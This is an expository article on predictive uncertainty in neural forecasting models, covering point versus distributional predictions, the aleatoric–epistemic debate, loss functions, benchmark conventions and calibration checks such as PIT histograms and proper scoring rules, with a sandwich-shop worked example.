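# Predictive uncertainty in neural sequence models: point predictions, distributional outputs and calibration

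## What does a sequence model predict, and what does a single number leave out?

A sequence model is a computer program that takes a series of observations in order and predicts what comes next. The observations may be daily sales, hourly temperatures, the positions of a pen on paper or the words of a sentence, and their order carries information. Neural sequence models learn from examples how to predict, and people use them to forecast electricity demand, traffic and the weather, and to produce speech and text.

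Any sequence prediction task has a context window, which is the stretch of the past that the model receives as input, and a horizon, which is the number of future steps it predicts. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a Google DeepMind weather model with a context window of just two states of the atmosphere, six hours apart. Its horizon is fifteen days, or sixty steps of six hours, and each state holds 84 quantities at every point of a global grid.

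Many sequence models return one value for each future step, such as 23 degrees or 400 cars. This is a point prediction, and it doesn't indicate how far the outcome may lie from it. A predictive distribution instead gives the probabilities that a model assigns to all possible values, given the past. In their survey *Beyond Point Forecasts*, Besher, Pathak and colleagues (2026) write this distribution as *p*(*y*<sub>T+h</sub> | *Y*<sub>1:T</sub>), where *Y*<sub>1:T</sub> is everything observed up to time *T* and *h* is the number of steps after that. They add that a model may predict each step separately or all the steps jointly. Their examples of people who need more than a point prediction include health authorities planning hospital capacity and financial risk managers, for whom unlikely bad outcomes matter more than the expected one.

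### From the past to a prediction

A recurrent network processes a sequence one observation at a time, using each observation to update a list of numbers called the hidden state: *h*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*h*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*<sub>t</sub>). The function *f* is the same at every step, and training sets its weights. After the last observation, the network retains only the final hidden state. This list has the same length whether the history covers a week or ten years, so new information can displace old information. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a widely used recurrent design, reduces this loss with gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state is kept at each step.

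An attention-based network, of which the transformer is the best-known kind, has direct access to every position in the context window. For each position it computes three vectors: the query, the key and the value. To summarize the past at the latest position, it compares that position's query with the key of every position in the window, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and averages the value vectors using those weights. A network that forecasts Saturday's sales can therefore put a large weight on last Saturday and a small one on Thursday, regardless of how far back each day is. Real networks stack many layers that each perform these steps. In the standard design, the amount of computation grows with the square of the window's length.

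Both designs compute a deterministic summary of the past, so the same history always gives the same list of numbers. The network can still represent uncertainty about the future. Its last layer, known as the output head, turns the summary into a prediction, and the designer decides what form that takes. If the head produces one number per step, the result is a point prediction. If it produces a probability for each possible outcome, or the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve, the result is a predictive distribution, even though the computation is still deterministic. Neither architecture requires point predictions. The habit of using them has more to do with training, since common ways of scoring errors reward predicting the average.

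### Tomorrow's demand at a shop

Suppose a shop sells fresh sandwiches, and a model predicts tomorrow's demand from the demand of the past eight weeks. On roughly one day in three a coach full of tourists stops outside. To keep the arithmetic short, let demand come in tens, and let the model assign these probabilities:

| Sandwiches demanded | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
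| Probability | 5% | 30% | 25% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The bottom row is the predictive distribution. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes is expected to fall. Here 5% of the probability lies below 20 and another 5% lies above 70, so 20 and 70 can serve as the 5% and 95% quantiles. The 50% quantile, or median, is 30. The range from 20 to 70, inclusive, is a 90% prediction interval, which means the model assigns a 90% probability to the outcome falling inside it. Whether the outcome does fall inside on 90% of actual days is a question of calibration, and answering it requires comparing the predictions with real outcomes.

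The average of this distribution is 38.5, and a model that returns one number would typically return something close to that. But 38.5 could also be the average for a shop that supplies a single office, where demand always stays between 35 and 42. That shop's owner can order 42 sandwiches every day and waste very few. For the first shop, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 21 sandwiches, which the point prediction leaves out.

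Adding a margin of error to the number would help only partly, because the uncertainty is lopsided. The 90% interval runs from 10 below the median to 40 above it. A symmetric margin around 38.5 that extends up to 70 also extends down to 7, which is lower than demand ever falls.

The prediction of 38.5 also hides the gap between ordinary days, when demand averages about 25, and coach days, when it averages about 64. An owner who orders 40 sandwiches has at least ten left over on 60% of days, runs short on 35%, and has exactly enough on 5%. The prediction interval of 20 to 70 doesn't show this gap either, because it could be the same whether demand near the middle was likely or very unlikely. Only the full distribution, or a set of closely spaced quantiles, shows that there are two distinct likely outcomes.

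Point predictions, intervals and quantiles are all summaries of the predictive distribution, as Besher and colleagues note, and one cannot recover the distribution from a summary. If a missed sale costs the owner three times as much as an unsold sandwich, the order with the lowest expected cost is the 75% quantile, which is 60. If the costs are reversed, it is the 25% quantile, which is 20. The owner could not work out either order from 38.5 alone.

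Weather forecasters face the same problem on a larger scale. Most machine-learning weather models have been deterministic, and according to Alet and colleagues they typically produce a forecast close to the "average". A dangerous storm that will probably not arrive barely affects that average, even though it is the case people most need to prepare for.

### Chance and ignorance

Some of the spread in a predictive distribution would remain even if the best model for the available inputs were known. This is aleatoric uncertainty. The rest is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right and could be reduced with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone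 who speaks no Swahili may well give even odds both times, but a dictionary would remove only their uncertainty about the word.

The difference may not matter to someone who must decide immediately, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede. It starts to matter when the decision can wait or someone can collect more information. A shop owner with ten days of records has a poor estimate of how often coaches stop, and another month of records will improve it. After ten years of records, that uncertainty has mostly gone, but the owner still cannot tell whether a coach will come tomorrow.

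If the coach company publishes a timetable, the model can take it as an extra input. The distribution in the table then splits into one of 10 to 40 sandwiches on days without a coach and one of 50 to 80 on days with one. The standard deviation drops from 21 to 7 or 9, depending on the day. The timetable removes uncertainty that looked irreducible and that more of the old data could never have removed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which two overlapping classes of data points separate completely once each point has a second measured feature. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance.

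So the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which inputs the model receives. Alet and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible randomness "from the perspective of a model", because the atmospheric states they feed into FGN, their weather model, do not capture the weather completely. With a chatbot, the boundary can move during a conversation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, point out that a vague question leaves uncertainty that is irreducible given the words so far, but that a single follow-up question may remove it.

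### Is the distinction well defined?

Researchers disagree about whether a boundary that moves like this is a harmless convention or the sign of a confused idea. Much of the argument concerns one formula. Let θ stand for the models that remain plausible after training, and let *H* be entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is: zero when one outcome is certain, and one bit for a fair coin. Then

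*H*(*Y*) = E<sub>θ</sub>[*H*(*Y* | θ)] + *I*(*Y*; θ).

The left side is the total uncertainty about the outcome *Y*. The first term on the right, usually called "aleatoric" uncertainty, is the uncertainty in each plausible model's prediction, averaged over the models. The last term, the mutual information, is called "epistemic" uncertainty. It is the amount by which the total would fall, on average, if one learned which model was right. The equation is a theorem, but the labels are disputed.

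One complaint is that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" cover too many things. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) list a model's uncertainty, the change in that uncertainty as data arrive, the model's accuracy, and the scatter in the data themselves, and they show that well-known papers switch between these meanings. They argue that, with limited data, the "aleatoric" term only estimates the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate. Kirchhof and colleagues show that two reasonable definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite results. In their example, a learner has ruled out every hypothesis except two, that an event is certain or that it is impossible. Epistemic uncertainty is then as high as it can be if it is defined as disagreement among the remaining models, but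 close to zero if it depends on how many models remain.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) uses a small example to prove that the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that more data can reduce, contradicts its standard measure, mutual information. Inputs are either 0 or 1. All the training data have input 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. At input 1, the label always equals a hidden bit, fixed in advance, about which the coin flips carry no information. The mutual information for the label at input 1 is one bit, so by the measure all of the uncertainty about that label is epistemic. But further training data, all with input 0, would not reduce this uncertainty, so by the definition none of it is epistemic, even though a single observation at input 1 would remove it.

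The shop has the same problem if it has never opened on a Sunday. Ten more years of weekday records may not help it predict Sunday demand, while records from a few Sundays would help a great deal. Young therefore proposes three categories in place of two: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. The strict contradiction holds only if the training data contain no examples of the second kind. In a version of the example with noisy labels, Young shows that even a small share of such examples eventually reduces the uncertainty. But a dataset of *n* examples barely reduces the uncertainty unless that share is at least about 1/*n*, so the problem remains in practice.

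The best defense of the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty comes from Sale and colleagues (2026), as reported in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026). On this view, the split was always relative to a stated setup, which specifies whether one may add data, add features or use a richer class of models. The same uncertainty can therefore be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another without contradiction, and the critics have found faults in particular formulas but not in the distinction itself. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) gives some mathematical support for the idea that the split can have a precise meaning. It considers models that predict a mixture of distributions, and proves that the aleatoric estimate is correct on average over the inputs that receive the same prediction, under the demanding but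 definite condition that the mixture matches the true one across those inputs.

The two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Young anticipates the reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data or other, and answers that this reply gives up the textbook definition, which mentions only more data. That seems right, and Sale and colleagues appear willing to give up that definition. The distinction they defend has to be specified further each time someone uses it.

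An experiment by Alamri and colleagues shows how easily people can misclassify uncertainty when they don't specify what would reduce it. They trained small networks on a two-class problem for which they knew the true probabilities. With 20,000 training examples, networks with only one or two hidden units remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have reduced this excess uncertainty, so the textbook test would classify it as noise in the data. Wider networks trained on the same number of examples eliminated it. In a companion experiment, a network trained on few examples was overconfident, and its uncertainty rose as data were added, even as its predictions moved closer to the truth. Alamri and colleagues conclude that one should always ask which resource would reduce a given uncertainty. The sandwich shop's owner could seek a longer record, a bigger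 network or a coach timetable, but needs the timetable to know what to order on a day when a coach is due.

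## Why do so many sequence models return a single number?

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the outcomes in the training data. *Halo* (2026), a study of forecasting losses, reports that the two most common losses in deep forecasting are mean squared error and mean absolute error. Both compare one predicted value with one observed value at each step, so a network needs to output only one number per step to be trained and scored. The choice between the two losses also determines which number the network learns to return.

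### The best guess under each loss

Suppose that different outcomes *Y* can follow the same history *x*, and that the network must give one value *a* for all of them. Let μ be the conditional mean, E[*Y* | *X* = *x*], which is the average outcome after that history. Writing *Y* − *a* as (*Y* − μ) + (μ − *a*) and squaring it gives

E[(*Y* − *a*)² | *X* = *x*] = Var(*Y* | *X* = *x*) + (μ − *a*)².

The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on *a*, and the second is zero only when *a* = μ. So the conditional mean minimizes the expected squared error, and the remaining error is the variance of the outcomes after that history.

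Expected absolute error is lowest when the prediction *a* is the conditional median. Raising *a* by a small amount adds that amount to the error for every outcome below *a* and subtracts it for every outcome above. The expected error therefore falls while more than half of the probability lies above *a*, and rises once more than half lies below.

For the sandwich shop, whose demand has a mean of 38.5 and a median of 30, the two losses lead to different forecasts. Predicting 38.5 gives an expected squared error of about 423, compared with 495 for predicting 30. But predicting 30 gives a lower expected absolute error, 16.5 compared with 18.2.

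Neither loss requires the prediction to be a value that can occur. Suppose a vehicle approaching a fork will end up at position +1 or −1 with equal probability. A prediction of 0 is always wrong by exactly 1, so its expected squared error is 1. A prediction of +1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, which averages 2, and the same holds for −1. Training on squared error therefore pushes the network toward 0, a point between the two roads where no vehicle goes. If two approaches in the training data look identical but one vehicle went left and the other went right, the network has to give the same output for both, and the midpoint minimizes their total squared error.

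Absolute error doesn't fix this. When vehicles split evenly at the fork, every prediction from −1 to +1 has an expected absolute error of 1, so the loss doesn't favor either road over the verge between them. If 60% of vehicles go to +1, the median is +1 and the model predicts that road, but its output doesn't show that 40% take the other one. With the same split, the squared-error prediction is 0.2, which is still between the roads.

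### Why predictions vary less than outcomes

Averaging over possible outcomes also makes a series of predictions smoother than the series it predicts. The law of total variance splits the variance of the outcomes into two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *X*)].

The first term on the right is the variance of the ideal mean prediction across histories. The second is the average variance that remains once the history is known. Since the second term cannot be negative, the ideal predictions cannot vary more than the outcomes, and they vary less whenever the history does not fully determine the outcome.

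Given the coach timetable, the shop's model would ideally predict about 24.6 sandwiches on ordinary days and 64.3 on coach days. These predictions have a variance of 358. The remaining 65 of the total variance in demand, 423, comes from variation within each kind of day. No prediction exceeds 65 sandwiches, although demand does on 15% of days. Without the timetable, and if past sales don't help predict coaches, the ideal mean prediction is 38.5 every day, with zero variance.

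The smoothing usually increases with the horizon. If each value in a series is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise, the variance of the best mean prediction is 81% of the series' variance one step ahead but only 12% ten steps ahead, because by then the latest observation is only weakly related to the outcome. This is one reason deterministic weather models produce blurred maps at long range.

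All this describes ideal predictions. A trained network computes some other function *f*(*X*), and its expected squared error is

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

Any movement in the forecast that doesn't follow the conditional mean increases the second term. A forecast with ups and downs like those of the real series can therefore look more realistic than the ideal forecast and still score worse.

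### Flat forecasts for a currency

Financial prices are an extreme case, because their conditional mean barely changes. Transformers trained on them tend to forecast values close to the last observed price. Andreoletti (2026), in *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series*, argues that the squared loss causes this, although many have blamed noisy data, too little data or the wrong architecture.

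The proof applies the result above to a trajectory of *H* future prices. The loss adds up the squared errors at all *H* steps, so the best forecast at each step is the conditional mean for that step. Andreoletti then assumes that prices form a martingale, which means that the expected next price, given everything known so far, is the current price. The expected price at every later step is then also the current price. If the last observed price is *X*<sub>t</sub>, the best forecast is (*X*<sub>t</sub>, …, *X*<sub>t</sub>), a flat line, and the best forecast of every price change is zero.

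Real prices are not exact martingales. Andreoletti cites a long empirical literature in which the predictable part of average returns is weak and unstable, and argues that the conclusion holds approximately whenever the conditional mean stays close to the last price. The martingale assumption also allows calm and turbulent periods to cluster, so the spread of future prices may be quite predictable even though their mean is not. The best point forecast is the same flat line after a calm morning as after a turbulent one, so it gives a trader no information about how far the price might move.

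A second result shows that a powerful model can do worse when it doesn't return the flat line. It assumes that each future price equals the current price plus noise, with a total noise variance of *H*σ² over the trajectory. A simple forecaster multiplies the last price by a constant learned from *n* training examples and repeats the result at every step. The constant ends up close to 1, and the expected squared error is *H*σ² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. A more flexible forecaster, a nearest-neighbor rule, finds the past window most similar to the current one and copies the prices that followed it. Those prices contain their own noise, independent of the future noise, so the two variances add and the expected squared error is at least 2*H*σ².

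The wiggles in such a forecast look like market movements because they are copied from past ones, but they are noise and double the expected squared error. The same happens in the fork example, where predicting one of the possible outcomes gives an error of 2 and predicting their average gives an error of 1.

The proof covers nearest-neighbor rules and does not show that a trained transformer behaves like one. Andreoletti extends it by arguing that a sufficiently flexible network could approximate such a rule, but this doesn't show that training would produce that approximation. If the rule averaged the outcomes of the ten most similar windows instead of copying one, the noise would add about 10% to the error instead of 100%, and a network may well average over many examples. The paper's two results also rest on different conditions. The claim that more data brings a network closer to the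 flat line assumes that, with enough data, training error matches true error for every function the network can represent. The nearest-neighbor rule breaks that assumption because it reproduces its training data perfectly, however much noise they contain. The theory alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network converges to the flat line or keeps reusing noise.

Andreoletti's experiment tests the idea on the exchange rate between the euro and the US dollar, sampled every 30 seconds from the end of 2020 to July 2025. Each of the 1,159 trading days is one example. The input is 451 observations from 13:00 to 16:45 UTC, and the target is the next 30 observations, or 15 minutes, though the paper also describes the target as running until 18:00, which would take 150 steps. The flexible model is PatchTST, a widely used transformer that cuts the input into short segments called patches. Andreoletti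 trained it on the first 811 days and compared it with the one-parameter linear model. On the final 20% of days (about 233), PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times that of the linear model, and its error was larger on 92% of the days. Elsewhere, the paper's text gives these results as "nearly three times" and 94%, which doesn't match its own formulas.

A ratio of 1.71 is large. If the flat line really is the conditional mean, the extra 71% is the average squared distance between PatchTST's forecasts and that line. The forecasts then strayed from it by about 84% as much as the actual prices did, in root mean square. Both this and Andreoletti's report that larger networks widened the gap in preliminary runs fit the account of reused noise. But 811 examples are very few for a transformer, and a network that was poorly tuned or started its forecasts at the wrong price level would also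 do worse than a flat line. Retraining the model on different days and checking whether the wiggles change could separate these explanations. The experiment shows that a more elaborate point forecaster can be much worse than a trivial one. Andreoletti suggests predicting the full distribution of future trajectories, where the remaining structure lies.

Electricity use and traffic, by contrast, follow daily and weekly cycles, so their conditional mean moves a great deal and a more capable network can track it more closely. The success of point forecasters on such data has helped to make them the norm.

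### Benchmarks, convenience and software defaults

The habit of scoring single-number forecasts is older than deep learning. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, surveyed the 2008 volumes of twelve leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. Of the 208 papers that scored forecasts by an average error, 177 used squared error.

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces the protocol of current long-term forecasting research to Informer, a transformer published in 2021. The Informer paper reported mean squared and mean absolute errors on a few standard datasets at fixed horizons, such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. Later papers did the same so that results would be comparable. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto call the outcome a "metric monoculture", in which tiny reductions in these errors count as progress. In their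 illustrative results table, three recent methods have mean squared errors of 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312 on one dataset.

Papers from 2026 still use the protocol. *MSAR* (2026), which presents a new forecasting model, reports squared and absolute errors for long horizons and three point-error measures for short ones. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026), a comparison of model components on 13 long-term datasets, uses the same two long-term measures and cites "most prior works" as the reason. *QuitoBench* (2026), which introduces a new benchmark, checks whether its rankings depend on the metric, but it compares only absolute and squared error. The overall rankings barely differ, although the same model is best on both metrics in only 54.4% of individual forecasting cases.

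Other benchmarks now score distributions as well. GIFT-Eval combines a scaled absolute error with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores predictive distributions. *Zeus* (2026) describes GIFT-Eval as covering 144,000 series from 23 datasets. *It's TIME* (2026) ranks models by the same two measures, and *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) uses squared error and CRPS. *fev-bench* (2025) scores a point forecast and nine quantiles on each of its 100 tasks. In the survey by Besher and colleagues, seven of 13 forecasting resources evaluate predictive distributions, but only three of the eight classed as benchmarks do.

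Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue from the incentives that benchmarks create, but they don't measure how much those incentives matter. Their main concern is that averaged errors neglect trends and seasonal patterns. Researchers can predict a distribution and submit its mean to a leaderboard based on squared error, but they get no credit for the rest of the distribution, so the results table won't show their extra work. Benchmarks that score distributions encourage researchers to predict them. Most newer time series foundation models, which are forecasters pretrained on many unrelated series, predict distributions, as Besher and colleagues report, though two prominent ones, Timer-XL and IBM's TTM, still give only point forecasts.

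Convenience is another reason, because a squared-error loss doesn't require anyone to choose the form of the distribution. The loss still implies a form. As *Halo* explains, minimizing squared error is equivalent to fitting a bell curve whose width is unknown but the same for every case. For absolute error, the implied curve is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A user of the trained network normally sees only the center of the curve. *Halo* presents evidence that networks make better point predictions when they also learn how the spread changes from case to case, so ignoring the width may reduce accuracy even for users who want only a single number.

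Point predictions are also easier to store and report. Gneiting attributes their survival partly to reporting requirements, communication and tradition. A point forecast for six future steps consists of six numbers, but an example in Unit8's *Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT)*, a documentation page for the forecasting library Darts, draws 100 samples for each step and returns 600 numbers.

Software defaults also encourage single-number predictions. Unit8's *Transformer Model* documents that the standard transformer in Darts minimizes squared error and has no probabilistic output unless the user asks for one. Unit8 lists the same defaults for N-HiTS, another popular network. For PatchTST, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives squared error as the default loss, although the same software can predict a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails. Nixtla's *PatchTST* gives absolute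 error as the default for the version in the NeuralForecast library. One person who trains PatchTST with default settings may therefore be estimating the mean while another is estimating the median.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer is an exception, since it predicts quantiles by default in Darts. According to its documentation, users need to request many samples to get meaningful results, but the function that tests the model on past data draws only one sample per step by default and scores it with the mean absolute percentage error. Even if the predictive distribution is exactly right, a single draw has twice the expected squared error of the mean, because the draw and the outcome each contribute the full variance. A user who keeps the default settings may therefore conclude that the probabilistic model is inaccurate.

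None of these obstacles comes from the network architecture. According to Nixtla's *Optimization Objectives*, the same NeuralForecast networks can return point forecasts or probabilities, depending on the loss the user selects. Tomar, Pathak and Chakraborty (2026) observe in *EngressionTS* that many leading deep forecasters still don't express uncertainty by themselves. They provide software that converts 13 standard designs, from simple recurrent networks to transformers, into models that generate many possible futures.

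### When one number is enough

People who act on a forecast often need a single number, such as how much stock to order. A point prediction is enough if it is that number.

Suppose demand for a product is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Each unit of unmet demand costs the retailer 4, and each unsold unit costs 1. If the retailer orders the mean, the expected shortage and the expected surplus are both about 8 units, and the average cost is about 39.9. Ordering one more unit saves 4 if demand is higher than the order and wastes 1 if it isn't, so the retailer should increase the order until the probability that demand falls below it reaches 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The 80% quantile is 116.8, and ordering that amount costs about 28.0 on average, 30% less than ordering the mean.

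The retailer needs only one quantile of the bell curve, 116.8. A network trained with a loss that penalizes shortages four times as heavily as surpluses would learn to return that quantile directly. It would also adjust its output if some days were more uncertain than others and the inputs showed which. With standard deviations of 10 on half the days and 30 on the other half, it would return 108.4 and 125.2, and the average cost would still be 28.0. If the retailer instead added the same safety margin to the mean every day, the best margin would be about 14 units and the average cost would be 30.5.

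Gneiting's general theory explains which losses lead to which summaries. A loss is *consistent* for a summary, such as the mean, if reporting that summary always minimizes the expected loss, whatever the distribution. If no other report does equally well, the loss is *strictly consistent*, and a summary that has such a loss is *elicitable*. Under mild conditions, the losses consistent for the mean are exactly those of the form

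*S*(*x*, *y*) = φ(*y*) − φ(*x*) − φ′(*x*)(*y* − *x*),

where *x* is the forecast, *y* is the outcome and φ is a convex function. Choosing φ(*t*) = *t*² gives the squared error. For the quantile at level α, they are

*S*(*x*, *y*) = (**1**(*x* ≥ *y*) − α)(*g*(*x*) − *g*(*y*)),

where *g* never decreases and **1**(*x* ≥ *y*) is 1 if the forecast is at least as high as the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.8 and *g*(*t*) = *t*, five times this loss is precisely the retailer's cost. The Huber loss, which squares small errors but treats large ones like absolute errors, has a target of its own. In *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021), the mean and the median appear as its limiting cases.

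Gneiting shows with a simulation what can happen when nobody specifies the summary. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset value on 100,000 days. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and reports the true conditional mean. The optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Lower scores are better, and the relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast:

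| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist wins on relative error, though neither uses any information. The statistician reports the conditional mean, but the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the values are so skewed that their conditional median is only 0.455 times their mean. If she knows which score will apply, she can report the summary that suits it, and her absolute error falls to 0.86 and her relative error to 0.75. Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a point forecast should either announce the loss in advance or name the summary they want.

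When a model returns a single number, the mean is often the right choice. A company can multiply the price by mean demand to get its expected revenue, and it can add the daily means to get the expected total for a week. Quantiles generally don't add up this way. If the retailer's demand is independent from day to day, the 80% quantiles for five days sum to 584, but the 80% quantile of their total is 538. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto add that planners in energy and traffic may prefer a smooth, stable estimate of the trend to one that follows every fluctuation in the data.

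A point prediction is not enough when the decision changes after training or when different people use the same forecast. If the retailer's shortage cost fell from 4 to 1, the best order would be the median, 100, at an average cost of about 16. Continuing to order 116.8 would cost about 21.3, and the retailer couldn't tell from that number alone how far to reduce the order. With the whole distribution, the retailer could find the new order without retraining anything.

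Some quantities are not elicitable, which means that a network that outputs one number cannot, in general, learn them by minimizing an average error. Gneiting notes that one of these is conditional value-at-risk, which banks use to measure the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. To predict it, a bank has to estimate more of the distribution and calculate it from that estimate.

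## How can one tell whether a predicted distribution is right?

The sandwich shop's model gives a 5% probability to demand of 80 tomorrow. If demand is 80, the model may have been wrong, or it may have been right about an unusual day. One day's sales can't show which, because the forecast is a whole distribution and the outcome is a single number. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, suppose that each case *t* has a true distribution *G*<sub>t</sub>, that the forecaster issues a distribution *F*<sub>t</sub>, and that the outcome *x*<sub>t</sub> is one random draw from *G*<sub>t</sub>. Nobody observes *G*<sub>t</sub>, so a test can use only the forecasts and the outcomes. It therefore has to combine many cases, and its result depends on which cases it combines.

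### Coverage, histograms and spread

Predicted distributions are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the prediction intervals. If 90% intervals contain only 70% of outcomes, the model is overconfident, and if they contain 98%, it is underconfident.

Measured coverage also varies by chance. Over 100 independent days, the measured coverage of a perfectly calibrated 90% interval has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a result of 86% is weak evidence of miscalibration. Over 10,000 days, the standard error is 0.3 points. Forecasts for neighboring days are often not independent, since one storm can cause errors in several of them. Measured coverage is then less certain than it would be with the same number of independent forecasts.

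Correct coverage at one level doesn't guarantee it at others. Gneiting and colleagues examined 5,136 forecasts of wind speed, each made two hours ahead, at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. One standard statistical model predicted bell curves. Its 90% intervals contained 90.4% of outcomes, but its 50% intervals contained 55.6%. Someone who checked only the 90% intervals would have missed that the distributions were too wide in the middle.

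The probability integral transform (PIT) allows a check of all levels at once. For each case, one computes *p*<sub>t</sub> = *F*<sub>t</sub>(*x*<sub>t</sub>), the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than the actual outcome. If the forecast distribution is continuous and correct, this number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, because

P(*F*(*X*) ≤ *p*) = P(*X* ≤ *F*<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)) = *p*.

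A histogram of the PIT values over many cases should be flat. A U shape means that too many outcomes landed in the tails of their forecasts, usually because the distributions were too narrow. Forecasts of the right width also produce a U shape if their centers are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. A hump in the middle means that the distributions were too wide. A slope indicates bias. If the bars rise toward the right, outcomes tended to be higher than predicted. In a histogram with 20 bars, the two outermost bars contain the outcomes that missed the 90% interval.

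Many models return a set of sampled possible futures, called a forecast ensemble, instead of a formula for the distribution. One can sort the members and record where the outcome ranks among them. With nine members there are ten possible ranks, and each should occur in about 10% of cases. The shapes of a rank histogram have the same meanings as those of a PIT histogram.

Weather forecasters also use the spread-skill ratio, which compares how far apart the members are with how far their average is from the outcome. For ensembles of *M* members,

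spread-skill ratio = √((*M* + 1)/*M*) × √(average ensemble variance) / (root mean squared error of the ensemble mean).

A well-calibrated ensemble has a ratio of about 1, and an overconfident one has a ratio below 1. The factor in front corrects for small ensembles. If the members and the outcome come from one distribution with variance σ², the difference between the members' average and the outcome has variance σ²(1 + 1/*M*). Without the correction, a perfect ensemble of ten members would have a ratio of 0.95. Bias in the forecasts can also bring the ratio below 1, because it increases the error without changing the spread. And since the ratio uses only variances, it can't be used to detect that a forecast has one peak where the outcomes have two.

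### Calibrated forecasts can be useless

Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation in which forecasters of very different quality pass these checks. Here N(*m*, *v*) is a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *v*. In each of 10,000 cases, the current state μ is drawn from N(0, 1) and the outcome from N(μ, 1). The ideal forecaster observes μ and predicts N(μ, 1). The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always predicts N(0, 2), the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster observes μ but predicts an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and the same curve shifted up or down by 1 at random. Hamill's forecaster, named after the researcher whose example it is based on, picks one of three flawed forecasts at random: N(μ + 0.5, 1), N(μ − 0.5, 1) or N(μ, 1.69).

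| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |

All four PIT histograms look flat. The spread-skill ratio doesn't distinguish between the forecasters either. For large ensembles drawn from these forecasts, it would be exactly 1 for the first three and about 1.03 for Hamill's.

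The forecasters do differ in sharpness, or how narrow their distributions are. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome is known, for example by the average width of the intervals. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) points out that the gap between a climatological forecaster and an ideal one comes purely from the information they use. The sandwich shop's distribution without the coach timetable and the two narrower distributions with it can all be perfectly calibrated, but only the narrower ones help the owner decide how much to order on a given day. A forecaster can even get exactly 90% coverage by giving an infinitely wide interval on nine days out of ten and an impossible value on the tenth.

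Gneiting and colleagues recommend choosing the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. This works only if the test of calibration is strict enough, and they prove that requiring a flat PIT histogram is not. In a numerical example of their construction, two situations are equally common, and the true distributions are N(0, 1) in the first and N(0, 0.25²) in the second. A forecaster predicts an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.5²) in the first situation, and the same mixture shrunk to half its width in the second. The first forecast is too narrow and the second is too wide, but their errors cancel exactly and the combined PIT histogram is flat. The forecasts have an average variance of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions, so if calibration is judged by the histogram, the rule prefers these forecasts to the true distributions.

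### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast distribution *F* and an outcome *y* and returns a penalty *S*(*F*, *y*), which one then averages over cases. It is *proper* if, whenever outcomes come from a distribution *G*, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than *G* itself:

E<sub>Y∼G</sub>[*S*(*G*, *Y*)] ≤ E<sub>Y∼G</sub>[*S*(*F*, *Y*)] for every *F*.

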